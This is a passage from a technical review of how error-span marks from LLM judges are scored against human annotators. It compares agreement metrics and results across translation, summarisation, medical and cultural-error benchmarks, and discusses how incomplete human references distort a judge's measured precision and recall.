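Mu-SHROOM kept every annotator's marks and used them in two scores (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025, *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*). The first was IoU, which compared the characters a judge marked with those that more than half of the annotators had marked. The second was Spearman's rank correlation between the judge's confidence in each passage and the share of annotators who had marked it.

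The English test set has 154 answers with 1,665 sets of marks. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of non-identical annotations that both contained marks. In 22.3% of the pairs, one annotator's marks lay within the other's and both had marked the same number of separate passages, as with Anna and Ben.

They propose Span Coverage F1 for this situation. Its precision is the share of the judge's marks that lie completely inside a reference mark. Its recall is the share of reference marks that contain at least one of the judge's marks. Ben scores 1 against Anna, but Anna scores only 0.50 against Ben, because her longer mark extends beyond his. The measure assumes that the reference shows the region in which an error lies, so a judge may mark a smaller part of that region but may not mark text outside it.

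To compare measures, Belikova and Rykov treated each annotator in turn as the judge. The reference was either the characters that most of the other annotators marked (the majority) or those that any of them marked (the union). The "nested" column shows cases where the annotator's marks lay strictly within the union. In the last column, an artificial judge marks one character inside each error.

| Measure | Majority | Union | Nested | One character |
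|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching, F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character-level F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The wider reference lowered every score except Span Coverage F1, which rose because more marks fitted inside the reference. Two further measures, adapted from tests of software that finds text in images, also fell. One dropped from 0.574 to 0.239 because it normally requires a judge to cover at least 80% of a reference mark.

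Nested marks get a perfect score by definition, so that score is not evidence that the measure is right. Single-character marks also get a perfect score, which is a serious weakness because they cover only 3.1% of the text in the reference. A reader who saw only the "2" of "28.5 days" highlighted would learn very little. The measure doesn't account for the number of marks either, so the judge with 41 one-character marks would also score 1.

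Belikova and Rykov advise reporting Span Coverage F1 with character-level F1 or IoU. This makes sense if boundaries are uncertain, but a developer who wants to check a penalty total still needs a measure that counts the errors, such as MPP.

### A text without errors

The convention for error-free texts, which gives 1 for no marks and 0 for any, is harsh. A judge that wrongly marks one comma as a minor error gets the same 0 as a judge that invents six major errors. Lyu and colleagues tested this by adding up to six false errors, one at a time, to human annotations of WMT 2024 translations. When the human had marked nothing, F1 fell for only 17.3% of the additions, because the first false error took the score to 0 and later ones could not lower it.

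Their alternative, SoftF1, is the character-based measure that worked best when they used it to choose among several annotations. It gives each character a value of 1 if it belongs to a major error, 0.5 if it belongs to a minor one and 0 otherwise. If *D* is the sum of the differences between the two annotations' values, *J* and *R* the sums of the judge's and the reference's values, and *L* the length of the text in characters, then

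$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{D}{L + J} \qquad \text{recall} = 1 - \frac{D}{L + R}$$

For an error-free sentence of 63 characters, the length of the example above, SoftF1 is 0.93 if the judge marks nine characters as a minor error and 0.56 if it marks 32 characters as a major error. In Lyu and colleagues' test, SoftF1 fell with every added error.

But SoftF1 also gives a high score to a judge that finds nothing. If the sentence has a nine-character minor error and the judge misses it, the score is again 0.93. In a 1,000-character answer, the same miss would leave the score above 0.99. High SoftF1 scores for long texts therefore mean little unless we know what a judge that marks nothing would score.

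Gamma is undefined when either set of marks is empty, so Kasner and colleagues exclude those texts from the gamma calculation and report a separate score for them. If neither annotator marks anything, the score is 1. If only one does, it is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of marks, so one mark gives 0.5 and four give 0.2. A separate score seems better because it shows how often a judge marks errors in a good text without letting those texts distort the main result.

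### The right words, the wrong severity

Suppose Anna calls the error about Earth's shadow major and Ben calls it minor. This difference doesn't affect MPP as Perrella and colleagues define it. Kasner and colleagues calculate F1 twice, once counting only overlaps between errors of the same category and once counting all overlaps. In their translation task, the categories are the severities, so the gap between the two scores shows how much the annotators disagree about severity.

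*Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (Macháček, Züfle and Klejch, 2026) explains the rule used in WMT's 2025 competition. Characters that both annotations mark with the same severity get full credit, and those they mark with different severities get half. Ben's 14 characters in "Earth's shadow" therefore count as 7. Adding the 9 from "28.5 days" brings his credit to 16, and his character-level F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.50.

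Macháček and colleagues had two annotators mark the same speech translations again after a month. For German, the annotator's F1 against the earlier marks was 55.5 out of 100 when severity was ignored and 52.5 when matches with different severities got half credit, so most of the disagreement was about which words were wrong. For Czech, F1 rose from 71.9 to 72.8 with half credit. Giving less credit can't raise F1, so the two calculations must differ in some other way.

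Half credit is easy to apply, but it doesn't reflect how much a mistake changes the penalty total. Anna's total is 6 points and Ben's is 2, because he called the major error minor. If he had called it major but missed "28.5 days", his total would be 5, much closer to hers. Yet the rule gives half credit for a wrong severity and none for a missed error. Another flaw, which Perrella and colleagues also note, is that it treats all false alarms alike, although an invented major error adds five times as many points as an invented minor one.

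### Different words for the same fault

Annotators can agree about a mistake and still mark different words. "Earth's shadow causes the phases" can be corrected by replacing either the cause or the effect, since Earth's shadow does cause lunar eclipses. One annotator might mark "Earth's shadow" and another "the phases". Their marks share no characters, so exact matching, character-level F1, IoU and MPP all give an agreement of 0.

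Huang and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they annotated Mu-SHROOM's English validation set themselves. Their IoU with the official reference was only 0.37 to 0.48, depending on the annotator. They found that people marked different passages even when they agreed about the facts. However, they also suspected that they had followed different guidelines from the official annotators and lacked the sources those annotators had used.

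MaxIoU compares the judge with each human annotator separately and keeps the highest IoU. This avoids penalising a judge for choosing one reasonable set of boundaries over another. But a judge can also score well by matching only the least careful annotator, and adding annotators can raise the score but never lower it.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* replaces marks with written descriptions of the errors. In one example, a summary says that the police ordered Amazon to cease operations, but the source says that Philips could continue. Highlighting "ordered by the police to cease operations" might suggest that someone other than the police gave the order. A description such as "The text says the company was allowed to continue" makes the error clear. Descriptions can also record omissions.

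Two descriptions of the same error rarely use identical wording, so a model has to match them. GPT-4o received each summary with two lists of errors, one from humans and one from the model under test, and decided which items described the same error. People did the same matching for 140 summaries. Measured against the human matches, GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92.

GPT-4o's matching is accurate enough to be useful, and its false matches partly offset the matches it misses. If it reports 100 matches, about 95 are correct. Those 95 are 92% of all the true matches, so there are about 103 in total. With human matching, the best F1 in the study would then have been about 0.69 instead of 0.67.

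Small differences between models are less certain. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, so it also matched descriptions it had written itself. It came second with an F1 of 0.59, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.57, and a slight bias toward its own wording could explain that gap.

Descriptions can also leave the number of errors unclear. The researchers started from explanations that other annotators had written, and had to split about half of them into several errors. For instance, one annotator objected that the source did not give two footballers' first names, and the researchers counted this as two errors. As with lists of missing items, how annotators split an explanation changes the penalty total.

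A judge's records can include both a span and an explanation, so a developer can use both to measure agreement. A program could pair the overlapping marks with MPP and send only the remaining ones to a model for matching by explanation, which would give the model fewer chances to make mistakes. This would still miss cases in which two annotators mark the same words for different reasons. If one objects to "28.5 days" because the number is wrong and the other because it has no source, their marks match perfectly and the disagreement appears only in their explanations.

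## How closely LLM judges match human annotators

LLM judges usually agree with human annotators less than the annotators agree with one another. The size of the gap depends on the kind of text, how serious the errors are and how agreement is measured. Most of the evidence comes from translation, and much of it concerns models that have since been replaced.

### Four models and three sets of translations

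In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues at Apple published a comparison of four models with human annotators. Part of it uses MQM data from WMT 2023, with translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. Annotators had marked each translation in three independent rounds. The researchers calculated F1 for every pair of human annotations and for every pairing of a human with a model, and averaged the results:

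| | Human and human | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
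| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the top row, two marks match if they share at least one character. From the third row down, they must also have the same severity or category.

Even the human annotators reached only 0.51 under this lenient rule. The models came fairly close to them on major errors and on mistranslations, the most common category. On minor errors, the models scored at most about half as high as the annotators. They hardly ever matched the annotators on punctuation, and all four models scored 0.00 on some rare categories, such as untranslated text. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen too few examples of rare errors in training.

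With weights of 5 and 1, disagreement about minor errors does limited damage to the penalty total. A judge that misses all three minor errors in the Moon answer still gets 10 points instead of 13. The low figures for omissions are more worrying, because missing the eclipse explanation alone would lower the total by more than that. (Models and annotators could mark the missing words in the source text, which an answer to a question usually doesn't have.)

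Most of the character positions the models gave were wrong, so the researchers searched the text for the quoted words and used the first match. This recovered most of the marks, but it would have misplaced some where the quoted words appeared more than once, which would have lowered the models' scores slightly.

The models might also have done better with more reasoning. Almaghout and colleagues switched off reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for GPT-OSS. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested three smaller models on unsupported statements in six kinds of text. All three did better with reasoning, with GPT-5-mini's score rising from 0.43 to 0.50.

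Almaghout and colleagues repeated the comparison on multi-paragraph texts from web pages, in 70 language pairs. Under the lenient rule, human annotators agreed with each other at 0.36, with Gemini at 0.33, and with the other three models at between 0.23 and 0.28. Agreement was lower than in the WMT 2023 results, but length can't explain the drop, because the English texts in both collections average about 140 words.

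Some of the human annotation was probably poor. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, the scores from the two rounds of human annotation agreed at about chance level or worse, while Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other. Gemini also matched the annotators on major errors better than they matched each other (0.24 against 0.20). That result partly reflects how little the annotators agreed, so it doesn't show that Gemini could replace a careful annotator.

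### Why the WMT 2025 figures are lower

The results of a competition at WMT 2025 look far worse. Systems had to mark the errors in translations for 16 language pairs and label each one major or minor (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Three teams took part, all with LLM-based systems, and the organisers added two versions of xCOMET. The teams' main entries and xCOMET had average F1 scores between 0.09 and 0.13. A second set of human annotations, scored the same way, reached 0.47.

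The published average for agreement between human annotators is too high. Two of the 16 language pairs had no second annotation, and the published figure can be reproduced only by counting both as perfect agreement. The average for the other 14 pairs is 0.40.

That average also hides enormous differences between languages:

| Translation | Second human annotation | Best automatic system |
|---|---|---|
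| English to Maasai | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Czech to German | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| English to Russian | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| English to Chinese | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| English to Japanese | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Annotators often marked an entire Maasai translation as one error. In Egyptian Arabic, Almaghout and colleagues estimate that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, which annotators were supposed to reject completely. Their four models received the same instruction but scored these translations highly because the meaning was right. The WMT measure counts characters, so one rejected translation can outweigh dozens of small errors, and two annotators who both mark a whole translation as an error agree almost perfectly.

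The second human annotation scored above 0.5 in four languages (Maasai, Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian). In the other languages, it averaged 0.27, still well above the 0.11 average for the entry by Yeom and colleagues. In Japanese and Chinese, however, it was barely better than the best system.

The Apple study also tested its models on most of the WMT 2025 data, and those results help to explain why its main figures are so much higher than the competition's. With any overlap counted as a match, its four models averaged 0.41 on the WMT 2023 data and 0.31 on the WMT 2025 data. Counting characters instead lowered the WMT 2025 average to 0.17. More than half of the drop from 0.41 to 0.17 comes from the change of measure, and the rest from differences in the texts, languages and annotators. The remaining difference from the competition results is small. The competition tested other systems,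 and its organisers gave only half credit for a mark with the wrong severity.

The WMT 2025 texts were probably harder to judge too, because the organisers deliberately chose passages that are difficult to translate. Most of the annotators also used ESA, and Perrella and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ESA annotators mark fewer errors than MQM annotators. A judge's extra marks then count as false alarms, even if they are correct. The competition systems had an average precision of 0.22 on the language pairs annotated with MQM and 0.10 on those annotated with ESA.

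Perrella and colleagues also warn that one person may have annotated the same translation twice in the ESA data, which would make the human agreement look better than it is. For their own comparison, they used older MQM data with three separate annotators per text. One annotation served as the reference, and they scored the other two and several models against it with MPP:

| Test set | Human annotations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235b |
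|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 0.44 and 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 0.28 and 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| English to German, 2023 | 0.37 and 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 0.40 and 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

This is the fairest of the translation comparisons because the measure gives every error equal weight and the annotators were different people. Humans were clearly better on translations into German, but the models roughly matched them on the two sets involving Chinese. On the WMT 2025 translations with MQM annotations, the same two models scored only 0.20 and 0.22, which also suggests the newer test is harder.

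### Forecasts, football reports and propaganda

Outside translation, the most detailed comparison is by Kasner and colleagues, who gave six models three tasks. In one, the models looked for errors in 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from data. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test provided the reference. In another, the models marked errors in 2,854 translations from WMT 2024. The last task was to find 18 propaganda techniques, such as loaded language and appeals to fear, in 100 news articles marked by experts. The table gives F1 when the category had to match, with F1 for overlap alone in brackets:

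| Model | Texts from data | Translations | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 (0.38) | 0.16 (0.26) | 0.07 (0.23) |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 (0.35) | 0.16 (0.27) | 0.05 (0.17) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.45) | 0.26 (0.37) | 0.10 (0.26) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 0.23 (0.39) | 0.17 (0.26) | 0.07 (0.21) |
| o3-mini | 0.33 (0.46) | 0.16 (0.28) | 0.09 (0.25) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.28 (0.46) | 0.17 (0.30) | 0.14 (0.34) |

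On texts generated from data, o3-mini, Claude and Gemini mostly agreed with the crowdworkers as closely as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. On propaganda, the experts agreed with each other much more closely than any model agreed with them. Gamma, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31 between experts and 0.20 for the best model. The models often found the right passage but chose the wrong technique, which is easy to do with 18 categories.

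Low agreement doesn't show whether the model or the human annotator is right, so Kasner and colleagues checked 216 of the models' marks themselves, without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 107 correct, 20 partly correct and 57 wrong. Another 27 were in the right place but had the wrong category, and the rest were undecidable. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini, which reason before answering, were right more often than the other three models. Only two of o3-mini's 36 marks were wrong, compared with 16 of GPT-4o's.

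Some of the wrong marks came from judging too strictly, such as calling a rounded number misleading. Better guidelines could prevent many of these. Others came from misreading the data, as when one model wrote that there were no wind speed measurements when there were. In a few cases, the model marked a correct passage and then explained that it was correct, for example by writing that the description of a game's duration "aligns with the data".

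The crowdworkers' marks were no more accurate than the model marks. On the texts from data, the researchers judged 49 of 108 human marks correct and 31 wrong, compared with 52 correct and 26 wrong among 108 model marks. They had drawn equal numbers of model marks from each category, so rare categories have too much influence on these figures. Still, agreeing with the crowdworkers as well as they agree with each other is not a very high standard for a model.

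Even in the model marks that the researchers judged correct, about half of the characters had no human mark. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that human annotators also miss errors in medical answers. Some of a judge's apparent false alarms are therefore real errors.

### Hotel summaries

Human annotators agreed even less in *Real-World Summarization*. Two crowdworkers compared each of 496 short hotel advertisements, which an LLM had written as summaries, with the hotel's description. They marked anything that contradicted the description, took it out of context or could not be checked against it. The F1 for overlap between annotators was 0.34 for the longer descriptions and 0.28 for the shorter ones. When the error type also had to match, it fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

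GPT-4o scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on the longer descriptions, depending on which annotators provided the reference. On the shorter ones, it scored 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the humans. The paper's conclusion that no model reached the human level is therefore true only of the longer descriptions.

Only 24% of the crowdworkers passed the attention checks, one of which described a hotel near Dubai's malls as having views of the Hudson River. Company experts later reviewed a sample of the passages that the human annotators had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half of them. The annotators may have marked statements as unsupported because they couldn't find them in a long description. Whether an LLM judge agrees with these annotators is therefore weak evidence of how good the judge is. A developer would learn more by comparing the judge's marks on fifty summaries with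 those of someone who knows the hotels.

### Too many marks or too few

GPT-4o made 258 marks on the summaries of longer descriptions, while the human annotators made 176 and 154. Gemma 3 made 85, and o3-mini made very few, but they were accurate. The researchers tried to make the models more lenient by changing the prompt and showing them a correct summary, but this led to more marks.

Kasner and colleagues' data show that the same model can mark too much in one task and too little in another. The average number of marks per text was:

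| Annotator | Texts from data | Translations | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.5 | 0.7 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.4 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| o3-mini | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.1 | 0.8 | 18.5 |

All six models marked more than the humans in the translations, which averaged 26 words. In the news articles, which averaged 914 words, all but Gemini marked far less. This fits Domhan and Zhu's finding that judges mark fewer errors as texts get longer, though the tasks also differ in other ways. A developer can't correct for a model marking too much or too little by multiplying its penalty totals by a fixed number, because the right number for translations would be wrong for articles.

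Some models also rarely leave a text unmarked. The human annotators marked no errors in 66% of the translations, while Llama marked none in 6% and GPT-4o none in 7%. Both models would therefore seldom give a perfect translation a perfect score.

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), most of the judges counted too many errors in reports where experts had found fewer than six, and too few where experts had found more. Penalty totals based on such counts would make good and bad reports look more alike than they are. Part of the effect may come from miscounting by the experts, since a report on which they counted unusually many errors may have had fewer. Such miscounting can't explain the results for missing findings, because the researchers had planted those errors and knew the true number. All the judges counted too few whenever a report had more than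 one missing finding.

A mark in the right place doesn't prove that the judge recognised the error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) gave 15 models pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one with the error corrected. On one dataset, when the models called the faulty note wrong, they pointed to the faulty sentence 69% of the time. But they often called the corrected note wrong too, and in an average of 38% of those pairs, they pointed to the same sentence in both versions. Comparing marks on the faulty note alone would have counted these as successes. Developers can test for this by correcting the errors in a few texts and running the judge again.

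### Newer models and long answers

Nearly all the models above date from 2025 or earlier. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had a newer one, GPT-5.2, mark translation errors in test questions that DeepL had translated into nine languages. A professional annotator for each language marked the errors in 25 items. Two marks counted as a match if their overlap covered at least 80% of the shorter one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.55, compared with 0.28 for xCOMET, 0.23 for Mistral Large and 0.15 for GPT-4o mini.

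GPT-5.2 found only 44% of the errors that the annotators had marked, and its precision must have been around 0.7. This is a big improvement on the older models with the same texts, although one of them, GPT-4o mini, is also much smaller. The sample was small, and the score ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Each language had only one annotator, so the score can't be compared with agreement between humans.

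There is less evidence on long answers. Huang and Lane combined existing human annotations of unsupported statements in translations, summaries, biographies, texts generated from data and two kinds of answers. GPT-5-mini scored 0.40 on answers to open questions, which a model had written without a source text. These answers came from two datasets, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.64 on the one where they averaged 46 words and 0.26 on the one where they averaged 278.

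Length is probably not the only reason for this difference. The other detectors, including one from the same research project as the dataset, also did badly on the longer answers, so the annotations may be part of the problem. Across all six kinds of text, 75% of the human marks overlapped with at least one of GPT-5-mini's, but its boundaries were often far off. Marks that were too long were over by 23 words on average, and those that were too short were under by 31.

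*JuICE* is the closest test of recent models on the kind of text people get from a chatbot. It covers 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice, averaging 32 sentences each, for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The judges had to mark cultural and linguistic errors:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
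| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The leading models in this test found about half of the errors, and about half of their marks were wrong according to the reference. Claude marked more cautiously, so a penalty total based on its marks would usually be lower than one based on Gemini's for the same answer. The differences between the three models may partly reflect how the reference was made. Two native speakers and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, searched each response for errors, and native speakers then checked every mark. The reference therefore includes errors found by earlier Gemini and GPT models, which their successors may also tend to find. No model's recall was above 0.48 on the errors that humans had found.

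Many of the errors that judges missed involved associations that local readers take for granted. One story set in Indonesia used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but many Indonesians associate it with funerals. Such errors, which depend more on interpretation than on facts, made up 47% of those found by humans, 39% of those found by Gemini 3 Pro and 24% of those found by GPT-5.1. Describing the categories in the prompt, with examples of each, helped the judges find more of these errors. A judge might do better on a factual question like the one about the Moon, which leaves less room for them, but *JuICE* did not include such questions.

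## Errors that human annotators miss

When researchers compare a judge with human annotators, they usually count the judge's mark as wrong if no human marked the same passage. This is fair only if the humans found every error. Several studies have checked whether they did, by having other people go over the texts more carefully or review the disputed marks, and found that ordinary annotations leave out many real errors, sometimes most of them.

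### How missing errors lower precision

Suppose an annotator marks Earth's shadow and the Apollo sentence in the Moon answer but misses the other three errors. Judge A marks all five errors, while Judge B marks only the same two as the annotator.

| Judge | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The annotator's two marks | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| B | The annotator's two marks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
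| A | All five errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | All five errors | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The incomplete reference puts the judges in the wrong order. It also makes B's penalty total of 6 look correct and A's total of 13 look more than double what it should be.

In general, let *p* be the share of a judge's marks that are real errors and *c* the share of real errors in the reference. If the judge finds the recorded and the unrecorded errors equally often, then

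$$\text{measured precision} = p \times c$$

If 90% of the errors a judge marks are real but the reference contains only half of all real errors, the judge's measured precision is 0.45. The loss of precision is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because people and models both find obvious errors more easily. This also means that measured recall is probably too high, since the errors missing from the reference tend to be the hard ones.

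Tests of whether a model can replace human annotators can also penalize a model for lacking the annotators' bias. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes such a test and tries it on simulated annotators. When a model was better than these annotators and did not share their bias, it agreed with them less, and its pass rate fell from 1.00 to about 0.90.

### Six minutes instead of half a minute

WMT's annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each translated segment in the 2024 English-to-Russian data. Popov and colleagues had 13 professional translators review eight versions of these texts without time pressure, using the researchers' own five-level protocol, RATE. A second group, in-house evaluators with good English but not necessarily translation experience, used ESA, as WMT had.

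| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The translators found 90% of the errors in the WMT annotation, which contained only 21% of the errors the translators found. The 90% is probably too high, because a segment counted as 100% whenever the WMT annotators had marked nothing in it. If that happened in half of the segments, for example, the figure for the other half would be 80%. The 21% should be less affected, since the translators presumably left few segments unmarked.

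Many of the extra errors were major. The translators placed 1.74 errors per segment at the two highest severity levels, which count as major, and only 0.33 at the lowest. WMT's annotators had marked 0.22 major errors per segment. With a weight of 5 for major errors and 1 for minor ones, the human-written translation's average total penalty rises from 0.99 to 9.38.

The protocol can't explain most of the difference, because the in-house evaluators used the same protocol as WMT and still found five times as many errors. The reason the translators found even more is less clear, because they differed from the in-house evaluators in expertise, time and protocol.

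If the translators' annotation were complete, the expected precision of a judge that made no mistakes would be only about 0.21 against the WMT annotation. Popov and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with Kocmi and Federmann's prompt. It found 85% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked (a figure inflated in the same way as the 90%) but only 44% of those that the translators marked. An incomplete reference can therefore make a judge's precision look too low, because correct extra marks count as false alarms, and its recall look too high, because many of the errors it misses are never counted.

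### Medical answers

*Beyond Majority Vote* shows how much the choice of reference can change the results for a real judge. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and decided whether each section, usually a paragraph or list item, contained a factual error. GPT-5 did the same. Medical experts and trained fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections, nearly all chosen because the annotators disagreed (402) or because only GPT-5 had reported an error (389).

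The experts confirmed errors in 83% of these sections and the fact-checkers in 71%. The individual annotators had found only about a fifth of the errors. Many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their reviews, the experts saw a major error before reading anyone's comments.

Among the first annotators, the medical professionals found the smallest share of errors, 12% by the experts' standard, compared with 37% for the AI researchers. The medical professionals could rely on what they already knew, while the others had to look up at least one source. The comparison is rough because the groups read different sections.

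GPT-5's precision depended almost entirely on the reference:

| Reference | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sections on which all first annotators agreed | 2% | 83% |
| The same, plus the medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% |

The first reference contained only six sections with errors. GPT-5 found five of them but also flagged a few hundred other sections. A developer with only this reference would have concluded that the judge was useless. The later references show that GPT-5 was usually right, although it missed some errors that people had caught.

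The 90% precision figure favours GPT-5, because the reviewers had checked the sections it flagged. When the researchers ran GPT-5 again, its new flags counted as false alarms unless someone had already confirmed an error there. Its precision against the experts' reference dropped to 82%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 83%. Adding a model's findings to a reference makes the reference more complete, but gives that model an advantage over models whose findings nobody has checked.

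The researchers also ran GPT-5 on MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers. Experts confirmed an error in 78% of the reviewed sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the dataset's annotators had not. The experts used a broader definition of error than the dataset does, so some confirmed errors, such as a remark about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, may have been outside the dataset's scope.

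People also mark errors that are not there. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) had people and GPT-4o decide whether a source passage supported a sentence in an answer. Some people chose "no support" even though the passage stated the claim directly, in its middle or at its end. When GPT-4o and the first human judge disagreed, a second human judge agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first. Such false marks in a reference lower a judge's measured recall, because the judge is counted as missing an error when it correctly marks nothing.

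### Human and model marks under review

In *JuICE*, one native speaker checked each human mark and two checked each mark by Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1. A mark entered the benchmark only if everyone who checked it agreed.

Averaged over the seven combinations of country and language, the reviewers accepted 76% of the human marks, 89% of Gemini's and 90% of GPT-5.1's. These rates are per review, and a model's mark needed two approvals, so the share of the models' marks that got both may be lower. In the worst case, where the two reviewers never rejected the same mark, about 78% of Gemini's marks and 79% of GPT-5.1's would have been approved twice, which is still at least as high as the rate for human marks.

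The models' higher acceptance rate does not make them better annotators, because more of the human marks concerned interpretation, which people can more easily disagree about. A model that marked only misspellings and wrong dates would have a high acceptance rate but miss much of what bothers a local reader.

### Do people accept a model's marks too readily?

A serious objection to these results is that the reviewers may have agreed too easily, because they saw a passage that someone had already marked as wrong, often with a persuasive explanation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards an LLM's suggestions. In the medical study, 8% of the experts' decisions changed from no error to an error after the experts read the comments. Some experts may have recognised an error they had missed, but others may simply have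 been persuaded by the comments.

Two studies tested professional translators for this tendency. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 marked errors in English-to-German translations. Annotators corrected the marks and then chose the overall score themselves, as in ESA. They ended up with 1.63 errors per segment, close to GPT-4's 1.51, while annotators working without help marked 0.45.

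To check whether annotators were still reading closely, the researchers garbled some passages and left the damage unmarked. Annotators who saw GPT-4's other marks noticed the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without help. However, they scored the damaged version lower than the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without help. GPT-4's marks apparently did not stop people from looking for other errors, but may have made their scores less sensitive to what they found.

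The assisted annotators' overall scores were also more consistent. The correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53, and the correlation between the same annotator's scores two months apart rose from 0.22 to 0.49. The assisted scores also agreed better with a separate MQM annotation, which suggests that some of the improvement was real, although seeing the same marks could make people agree even when the marks are wrong.

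The garbled passages tested whether annotators would miss an error that the model had missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators would accept false error marks. They marked random words in translated news as major errors and mixed these marks with real ones. Annotators left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones. Most annotators kept a smaller share, but one kept 79%. Marks on random words should be easy to reject, so annotators would probably keep a larger share of a good model's plausible false alarms.

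In the main experiment, annotators revised a complete set of marks without knowing whether it was their own, a colleague's or a model's. The results for English-to-German, as percentages of the original number of marks, were:

| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | 10 | 6 | 83 | 41 |
| Another annotator | 21 | 12 | 67 | 55 |
| An automatic system | 25 | 28 | 48 | 202 |

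Annotators revised the marks they were shown, and they were most critical of the automatic ones. When professionals reviewed a translation they had already annotated (first row), they kept most of their marks and added 41% more. In their first attempt, they had missed many more errors than they had marked wrongly.

The annotators in this study marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems, one of which was GPT-4 with Kocmi and Federmann's prompt. In the study by Zouhar and colleagues, which also used GPT-4 and translations from WMT 2023, GPT-4 marked more than three times as many errors as the unaided annotators. So whether a judge seems to mark too many or too few errors depends partly on how thorough the human annotators were.

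Giving annotators automatic error marks to revise saves little time. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, GPT-4's marks reduced the time per segment only from 58 to 52 seconds. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, but mainly because GPT-4 had supplied so many of the marks. Riley and colleagues found that revising automatic marks took 12% less time than starting from nothing for Chinese-to-English and 2% less for English-to-German. Skipping every segment in which GPT-4 marked no errors would save more, about 24% of the annotation budget, and would have changed the order of only one pair of translation systems.

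Zouhar and colleagues advise against using assisted annotations to evaluate automatic judges, since the reference would favour the model that supplied the marks. As a precaution, people can annotate the text before they see the model's marks. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order for labelling short texts in several languages, and the model still found examples that people had overlooked. This takes more work than correcting pre-marked text, but it keeps the first annotation independent of the model.

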